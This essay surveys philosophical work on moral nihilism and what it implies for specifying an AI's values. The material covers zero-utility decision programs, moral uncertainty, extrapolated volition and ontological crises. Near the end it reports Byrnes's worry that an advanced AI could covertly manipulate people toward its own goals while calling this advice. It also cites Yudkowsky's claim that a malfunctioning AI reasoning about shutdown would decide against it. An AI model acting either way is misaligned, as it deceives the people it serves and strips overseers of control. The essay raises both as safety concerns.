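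Kahane expects our aversion to pain, hunger and cold to survive, as well as our attraction to sensory pleasures, because these don't depend on beliefs about value. Moral ideals, long-term plans and our deepest personal projects probably wouldn't survive. The result might be a life of passing impulses, or something worse. He describes patients with abulia, a loss of will caused by brain damage, who can sit motionless and silent for long periods without feeling sad. One woman who recovered from a similar condition said that her mind had been empty and that "Nothing mattered." Kahane uses these cases to show that a conscious person need not go on wanting and choosing, though he doesn't claim that a philosophical argument would do this to anyone.

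An obvious objection is that philosophers who deny objective value seem to lead ordinary lives. Kahane answers that most of them deny only moral value, and that defending a radical view in print isn't the same as fully believing it. Anyone who did fully believe it and stopped acting as a result would be unlikely to publish about it. These are fair points, but they make his prediction hard to test, because almost any nihilist who carries on as usual could be dismissed as not a real one.

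The bird-watching example may also give his argument less support than he needs. People who lose interest in birds usually have something else that seems more worth doing, but a nihilist doesn't. People's desires can also influence their beliefs, as the top commenter in the 2008 thread expected.

Kahane and Yudkowsky may not disagree about the child on the tracks. Babies little more than a year old help other people, long before they have theories of value, so the impulse to rescue a child could well survive along with hunger and the fear of pain. Kahane's argument threatens commitments more when they rest on a judgement about what is worthwhile, such as giving to charities abroad. The vegan donor in the thread expected to lose such commitments, though the long-standing vegetarian had kept theirs.

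Kahane concludes that we should fear believing in nihilism when it is false, because we would then stop responding to things that do matter. If it is true, we lose nothing by not believing it. He therefore thinks we have practical reasons not even to investigate whether it is true. Yudkowsky, by contrast, offered people a line of retreat so that they could investigate without fear.

### Should an ordinary person want to know?

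Elliott and Isserow (2021), in *Don't Stop Believing (Hold onto That Warm Fuzzy Feeling)*, also advise most people not to look into the question, but for a different reason. They consider only moral nihilism, and they expect that people who came to accept it would behave much as before, but worry that they would lose something pleasant.

They imagine an ordinary woman, Alice, deciding whether to help Bob carry a sofa upstairs. She wants to help because he is her friend, because people would think badly of her if she refused, and because she believes it is right. Doing what she believes is right also gives her a "warm fuzzy feeling", their name for anything she values that depends on that belief, such as a sense of achievement. Alice is 90 percent confident that there are moral facts. An oracle that is never wrong offers to tell her for free whether there are.

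If the oracle says that nihilism is false, Alice helps Bob, as she was going to do anyway. If it says that nihilism is true, she still helps him but no longer gets the feeling. Let *p* be her confidence in nihilism, *y* the value to her of helping while she wrongly believes in morality, and *z* the value of helping once she knows the truth. If she would help either way, accepting the offer lowers her expected value by *p*(*y* − *z*). If *p* is 0.1 and the feeling is worth 1 unit, the expected loss is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. She gains nothing in return, so she should refuse.

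This simple version leaves out the possibility that Alice might enjoy doing right more if she were *certain* that morality was real. She thinks the oracle is nine times as likely to tell her that it is real as that it isn't, so in the example she should accept if certainty would add more than a ninth of a unit to the feeling. Elliott and Isserow expect the gain to be tiny for somebody who is already confident. That seems plausible for Alice, but less so for a person whose doubts keep them awake. The figure of 90 percent is a rough estimate from tutorials with philosophy undergraduates.

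The argument also works only if the feeling depends on believing that one has done *right*, rather than on having helped a friend. Elliott and Isserow cite evidence that people overrate their own morality much more than their intelligence (the Muhammad Ali effect). The usual explanation is that other people can easily check whether you are clever, but not whether you are good. Elliott and Isserow reason that helping others is also easy to check, so the image people protect must be of someone who does what is right. But kindness and loyalty are nearly as hard to check as goodness, and Alice could take pride in those without believing in moral facts.

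Their other main evidence is a study in which children saw one of three versions of a fairy tale. Four-year-olds enjoyed the tale more when the villain's punishment was harsher, while eight-year-olds liked it best when the punishment fitted the crime. This connects enjoyment with a sense of justice, but watching a villain get what he deserves is quite different from carrying a sofa.

Elliott and Isserow allow for exceptions. People with scrupulosity, a disorder that makes people agonise over whether they have done wrong, might be glad to hear that nothing is morally wrong, and philosophers may have professional reasons to find out. The two also assume that nihilists remain a minority, so their argument doesn't cover a society in which everyone has heard the oracle. As far as they knew, nobody had directly tested what believing in moral nihilism does to people.

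If they are right, people could lose something by becoming nihilists even if Yudkowsky's prediction about their behaviour is true. But that loss affects people who conclude that nothing is right, whereas Yudkowsky wanted his readers to conclude that "right" means something other than they had thought, so Alice could accept his theory and keep her warm feeling.

### What would correct a slaveholder?

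Even if people would carry on as before, that would be reassuring only if they were already behaving well, since following bad habits doesn't improve them. In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers someone who has given up on moral truth and decides to do whatever seems reasonable in each case, without worrying about principles. He calls this policy "whatever". One objection is that it "looks like the type of thing slaveholders could have said."

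Carlsmith, who leans towards anti-realism, admits that an anti-realist can't use this objection without explaining what makes a habit bad. His realist friends say that they would change a great deal if they stopped believing in moral truth, and would care less about consistency and helping others. Many of them are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness in the world as possible, so they accept that a vast number of barely happy lizards would be better than a human utopia. They hate this conclusion and would drop it at once if they felt free to.

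Carlsmith considers two reasons an anti-realist might have for continuing to do ethics, and finds both too weak. You might happen to like consistency, but that seems a weak motive next to suffering and death. Or you might worry that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for one swap after another and end up where they started with less money. He replies that this rarely happens in real life, and that fixing the cycle means giving up a preference you hold.

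Carlsmith's own answer, in a second essay, is that ethical thinking lets you see what you are doing as a whole and decide whether to go on doing it. He imagines a man who declares that he treats all men equally, and perhaps writes this into a country's founding document, while owning male slaves. Simple logic shows that he is not the person he thinks he is, but it doesn't yet require him to free anyone, since he could also become consistent by taking back the declaration.

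Carlsmith's next example is about that choice. You hear about a dog that spends months in a cramped crate before its owner eats it, and you are horrified. Then you remember that the pig on your plate lived much the same way, and you feel nothing. You realise that you care about whichever animals your culture happens to favour, so you would have gone along with brutalising dogs in a culture that did it. You could stop there and finish your pork chop, or you could look again at the pig and ask why the dog's suffering upset you. Carlsmith thinks that what you care about isn't fully settled until you act. If you put down the pork chop because of what happened to the pig, then you do care about pigs, even if you still feel nothing when you think about them.

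This is a better answer than "whatever", because it gives people a way to notice that they have been doing something they can't endorse. But a slaveholder could look steadily at his whole life, including what it is like to be one of his slaves, and choose to keep them. Yudkowsky would say that slavery is wrong whatever the man chooses, because the rightness function doesn't depend on his choice. Carlsmith doesn't try to explain what would make the slaveholder wrong. He expects that anti-realists can find an explanation, but concedes that they have a harder time than realists making sense of "getting it right".

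## What does it imply for specifying an AI's values?

Yudkowsky worked on metaethics because he wanted to build an AI. In *The Meaning of Right* he tells readers that they can stop arguing about what morality is and go back to their ordinary moral arguments. He couldn't do the same because, as a Friendly AI programmer, he had to make a physical system outside himself "do what's right".

The original post doesn't mention AI, so most of its implications for machines are inferred. A person who loses their theory of morality can still act on sympathy and habit, while a machine has only what its designers or its training gave it. The post's sentence about all utilities equalling zero describes a state that is hard to imagine in a person but that a computer program could easily be in.

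### A machine with no preferences

Suppose a computer drives a train, and a child has fainted on the tracks ahead. The program can brake, sound the horn in case somebody nearby can help, or do nothing. It scores each action and takes the one with the highest score, but all three score zero.

The program still picks an action. It goes down the list and stores the best action so far. If it switches only when a later action scores higher, it ends up with the first action and brakes. If it also switches when a later action scores the same, it ends up with the last one and does nothing. Whether the child lives therefore depends on whether a programmer typed ">" or "≥" and on the order of the list.

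In a comment on *What Would You Do Without Morality?*, Tiiba wrote that what a machine without values did would depend on how somebody had implemented "max(actionList)". Shutting down might be on the list, but making no choice is not. Tiiba expected the machine to move at random and never become more intelligent than a jellyfish. Designers therefore can't count on such a machine to sit still, since sitting still is just another action with a score of zero.

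A later commenter thought that people who gave up their ideological "shoulds" would soon find they still had drives and preferences that worked much the same way. A human train driver who had just heard the proof that nothing is right would probably still brake, but the program has no other motivation unless someone builds one in.

Another reader asked whether a sufficiently intelligent AI would realise that its goals were merely predefined, see no reason to follow them, and stop. Yudkowsky's child-saving planning machine, which he describes as too simple to feel existential angst, wouldn't do this. A cleverer machine might notice that its goal has no outside endorsement, but it would stop only if it cared about such endorsement. Designers could give it this weakness by accident, for instance by telling it to discover and do what is objectively right. Such a machine may have no way to choose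 what to do if nothing is objectively right.

### When the machine is only 99 percent sure

Now suppose the program is 99 percent sure that every outcome is worth zero and 1 percent sure that ordinary morality is correct.

| Action | Value if nothing matters | Value if ordinary morality is correct | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 10 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 |
| Sound the horn | 0 | 2 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 |
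| Do nothing | 0 | −10 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−10) = −0.1 |

The program brakes. It would also brake if it gave ordinary morality one chance in a million, because multiplying all the values by the same positive number doesn't change their order. One reader of the 2008 post concluded from this reasoning that if there was any chance of a flaw in Yudkowsky's hypothetical proof, their decisions should stay the same. The ranking disappears only if the proof has a probability of exactly 100 percent. The reader found this disturbing and became more inclined to accept Yudkowsky's view that 0 and 1 are not probabilities.

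This works only if the doubt covers everything. Suppose the program doubts morality but is certain that delays are bad, and braking causes a delay with a value of −0.5. Braking is then worth 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the program sounds the horn and drives on. A program that is nearly certain there are no *moral* values can therefore kill the child, even though near-certainty that nothing has any value would change none of its choices. The ambiguity between these two doubts, which confused Yudkowsky's readers, would matter a great deal in a specification.

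The philosopher Jacob Ross used the same percentages in a 2006 article, "Rejecting Ethical Deflationism". Tarsney (2018) quotes the passage in *Rejecting Supererogationism*. Ross imagines being 99 percent sure of nihilism while deciding which way to send a runaway trolley. The remaining 1 percent is in a theory that favours sending it left, which gives him some reason to do so. Nihilism gives him no reason to send it right, so nothing opposes that reason. Ross concludes that he can ignore nihilism when deciding what to do.

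But under nihilism, options may not have a value of zero. Ross defines nihilism as the view that no option is better than another *and* that no two options are equally good. On that definition, the "nothing matters" column of the table should be blank, which leaves no value to multiply by 0.99 and add to 0.1.

MacAskill's *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) argues that Ross's reasoning fails for a related reason. Ross seems to rely on the rule that you should choose one option over another if some theory you take seriously favours it and none favours the other. This rule can lead in a circle. Suppose one theory ranks option O above P and can't compare Q with either, a second ranks P above Q and can't compare O, and a third ranks Q above O and can't compare P. Someone who takes all three seriously must choose O over P, P over Q, and Q over O. MacAskill avoids the circle by applying the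 rule only when the remaining theories rate the two options as *equal*. Nihilism doesn't rate options as equal, so Ross can't use the restricted rule to ignore it.

The problem extends beyond nihilism. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord warn that any confidence at all in a theory on which values are radically incomparable might leave the expected value of almost every option undefined. They assume for the book's purposes that moral facts exist, since otherwise they would have nothing to investigate.

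Tarsney thinks Ross can avoid the circle with a different definition of equality. Two options are equal if neither is better than the other, both are better than exactly the same things, and exactly the same things are better than both. If nothing is better than anything else, every pair of options is trivially equal. In MacAskill's example, however, the first theory doesn't make O and Q equal, because O is better than P and Q isn't. So the circle disappears and Ross can still ignore nihilism.

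Tarsney is more worried about the objection that the rule is a claim about what you should choose, and an extreme nihilist denies that any such claim is true. If you are 99 percent sure of that kind of nihilism, you can be at most 1 percent sure of the rule. Tarsney suggests that rationality might require us to follow some rules whether or not we believe them, but he leaves open whether any such rules exist.

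This debate is about people. The objection about belief has less force as a prediction of what a machine would do, because a program can run its decision rule without believing it. Somebody still has to decide what the program does with a blank. If it treats the blank as zero or skips it, the 1 percent determines the result and the train brakes. If the blank makes the whole sum undefined, the outcome depends on how the programmer handles errors.

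### The light show

In Michael Vassar's version of the question, a Friendly AI puts on a light show and does nothing else, however often he rewrites it. The AI is extrapolating Vassar's own values, so Yudkowsky can't say in this case that the universe is merely missing a label.

Yudkowsky replied in the thread that he had laughed, because now he had to go through the thought experiment again. He supposed that the AI had shut itself down automatically each time, with the stop code "desirability differentials vanished", meaning that after extrapolation no outcome was more desirable than any other.

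In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky argues that such a shutdown should happen automatically, without consulting the AI's goals again, because a malfunctioning AI that reasoned about whether to shut down would probably decide against it. Vassar's AI would need an automatic mechanism simply because shutting down would score no higher than any other action.

Yudkowsky said he would first look at the code, find out what had happened and go on from there. He admitted that this wasn't in the spirit of the thought experiment and offered three other responses.

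One was to try simpler extrapolations until he found one in which some things were still desirable. If the trouble came from imagining people as "more the people we wished we were", he would stop worrying about that ideal and change his morality accordingly. This treats the extrapolation as advice, which a person can reject, but it leaves open when they should. Somebody who can reject an extrapolation because nothing in it is desirable might also reject one just because they dislike its conclusions. An unwelcome conclusion, though, still gives them something else to aim at, which the light show doesn't.

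Another response was to change himself into something with a coherent morality, though he didn't say how he would choose among the many coherent moralities. His last response was to carry on as before while thinking less about the far future, as if he had learned that he would die within a thousand years whatever he did. This is closest to his reassurance about the child on the tracks, because it keeps ordinary concerns and gives up only the distant plans that extrapolation was supposed to guide.

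### Rescuing the utility function

The light show might also happen because the AI had learned too much. Once it had corrected Vassar's picture of the world, that picture might no longer have contained the things he cared about. Yudkowsky considers this kind of loss in his 2016 Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function*. He proposes that when something you value turns out to be made of something other than you thought, you should by default go on valuing it.

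Yudkowsky asks us to imagine that people value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to *be* warm, just as you want your friends to be happy and not just seem happy. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. When you picture particles bouncing around, you feel no warmth. You could despair because nothing seems to be really hot and your sense of heat seems to have been an illusion. Or you could conclude that heat is real and made of moving particles, so warm water is as warm as it ever was.

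Yudkowsky thinks the despair arises because our emotions respond to the picture of the world we are born with, in which warmth isn't made of anything, and not to a picture of particles. Physics explains what heat is made of but not how to feel about it, so someone who says "there is really no such thing as heat" is adding a value judgement, that only heat without parts would be worth having. Humans can correct for this emotional response by making a habit of imagining warmth whenever they imagine fast particles. An AI that could modify itself might attach the value of warmth directly to the particles.

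The same reasoning applies to happiness, which some people think is pointless if it's "just neurons firing", and to rightness itself. Sometimes the old concept fits the new explanation less neatly. If people had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers as a kind of warmth, they would have to decide whether to keep valuing it after learning that it has little in common with the heat of a fire.

Yudkowsky then describes three kinds of agent:

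1. A confused agent cares about warmth, doesn't know what to make of the particles, and wants to resolve the conflict.
2. An agent that has erased its feelings about warmth doesn't value it and doesn't want to.
3. An agent that has transferred those feelings values the motion of particles as people used to value warmth.

The confused agent can become consistent either by dropping the value or by keeping it in its new form. After either change, it would be unmoved by arguments for the other, much as you would be unmoved by an argument for valuing paperclips. So the confused agent can't choose between the two options just by trying to be consistent.

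Yudkowsky argues for keeping the value by appealing to people who are still confused. He thinks that, on reflection, they won't find it very sensible to become an agent whose utility function is zero everywhere. He admits that this appeal uses the word "should", which itself needs rescuing, and that one could call it circular, though he prefers to call it self-consistent. But the agent that erased the value is self-consistent too, so the appeal works only on somebody who still has the value.

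Yudkowsky says it's perhaps lucky that humans can't rewrite their own code, because a person who has been talked into nihilism as an ideal still has the old feelings and can recover. A machine that had erased a value would have no such feelings left. If he is right, designers need to decide in advance what should happen to a machine's values when it revises its picture of the world, because they may not be able to persuade it to restore a lost value afterwards.

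### Which beliefs should an AI keep?

Yudkowsky proposes extrapolated volition as the target for an AI, so he has to decide which parts of a person to extrapolate. He considers someone who thinks "good" means what God wants and then concludes that there is no God. This person could mourn God's absence forever, obey the nearest thing to a God they can find, or return to the feelings they had before they adopted this theory of good and work out what those feelings imply in a world without God. Yudkowsky expects most people in this position to prefer the last option, because the theory came from a factual mistake.

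Going back to a person's raw feelings is less attractive when no factual mistake was involved. Yudkowsky imagines a woman who believes in private property partly because of facts about the East German economy. She then realises that property is made of atoms, and that her own body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could say that people can own atoms. She would probably not find an AI helpful if it threw out her theory and started again from her raw feelings.

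Arbital lists three instructions that a superintelligence might reasonably follow: to preserve people's moral theories wherever this doesn't take an enormous stretch, to distrust theories people reached by fragile reasoning, or to extrapolate only the feelings that came before any theory.

Yudkowsky gives arguments for and against having an AI discard people's moral theories. He thinks people are very bad at building such theories, and that most of today's are incoherent, evil or both. But babies aren't born believing that all sapient beings should have rights, and people may have reached this idea partly through the belief that God created every soul equal. An AI that discarded every theory people had reached partly through a factual mistake might discard this one too.

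He suspects that the choice between starting again from raw feelings and preserving theories depends on results nobody can yet calculate. Starting again might produce something selfish and angry, while preserving theories might produce a mess of claims about who is going to Hell. One solution is to let a single person look at the outcomes and say which is horrifying. But he points out that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified to see how little the future would think of a glorious death in battle.

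Specifying an AI's values also requires deciding whose volition to extrapolate. A commenter on the 2008 post worried that if morality is an extrapolation of each person's desires, anyone who programs an AI is morally obliged to make it extrapolate their own desires. This is less alarming if human values would largely agree after enough reflection, as Yudkowsky hopes, but a programmer would need stronger grounds for expecting that agreement.

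### Values that depend on a mistaken picture

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its values refer to things that its improved picture of the world no longer contains. Wei Dai, who wrote about such crises in humans in 2012, thought that people mostly avoid resolving them. We keep our old picture and our old values, and use physics only for particular problems, so we don't have to decide exactly which movements of particles count as pain.

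Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI with brain-like motivations, gives a current example in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026). He would like an AI that advises people without manipulating them, but he can't find a definition that separates the two, since even a plainly true fact can change what a person wants. He thinks our ordinary idea of manipulation relies on a mistaken belief in uncaused free will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we attribute the act to Bob's will rather than yours, as if neither will had a cause.

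Everyone's desires have causes. Byrnes expects an advanced AI to understand this and increasingly see people as systems that respond predictably to their circumstances. It might then gradually steer them towards its own goals while classifying everything it did as helpful advice.

Humans use the idea of manipulation despite the mistake behind it, and Byrnes considers whether an AI could do the same. He compares the idea to the way the moon seems to follow you as you walk at night. You could have that impression and still calculate lunar trajectories at NASA, because you would use physics and ignore the impression. He fears that an AI would likewise keep the concept of manipulation but plan with a more accurate model of people in which the concept plays no part.

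This is a problem for the rescue principle as a guide to engineering. Heat was easy to rescue because physics contains something that behaves like heat. Byrnes has looked for a counterpart to manipulation and suspects that there is no useful one. He also wonders why he should want an AI to avoid manipulation if the idea is confused. His answer, which he left for a later post, seems to be that "it all adds up to normality". That would reassure a person, but it wouldn't tell a programmer what to specify.

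One commenter was more hopeful, arguing that a general intelligence probably solves big problems by splitting them into smaller ones, and that it would fail if the part working on one goal kept overwriting the goals of the others. Any capable AI would therefore need some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and the commenter thought this might provide the definition that Byrnes wants. Byrnes replied that human minds don't have such separate parts. People keep their larger goal in mind while they work on a step towards it, just as they keep the rest of a painting in mind while they look closely at one corner. He took this to suggest only that an AI should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind in the same way, which many people already treat as the default plan.
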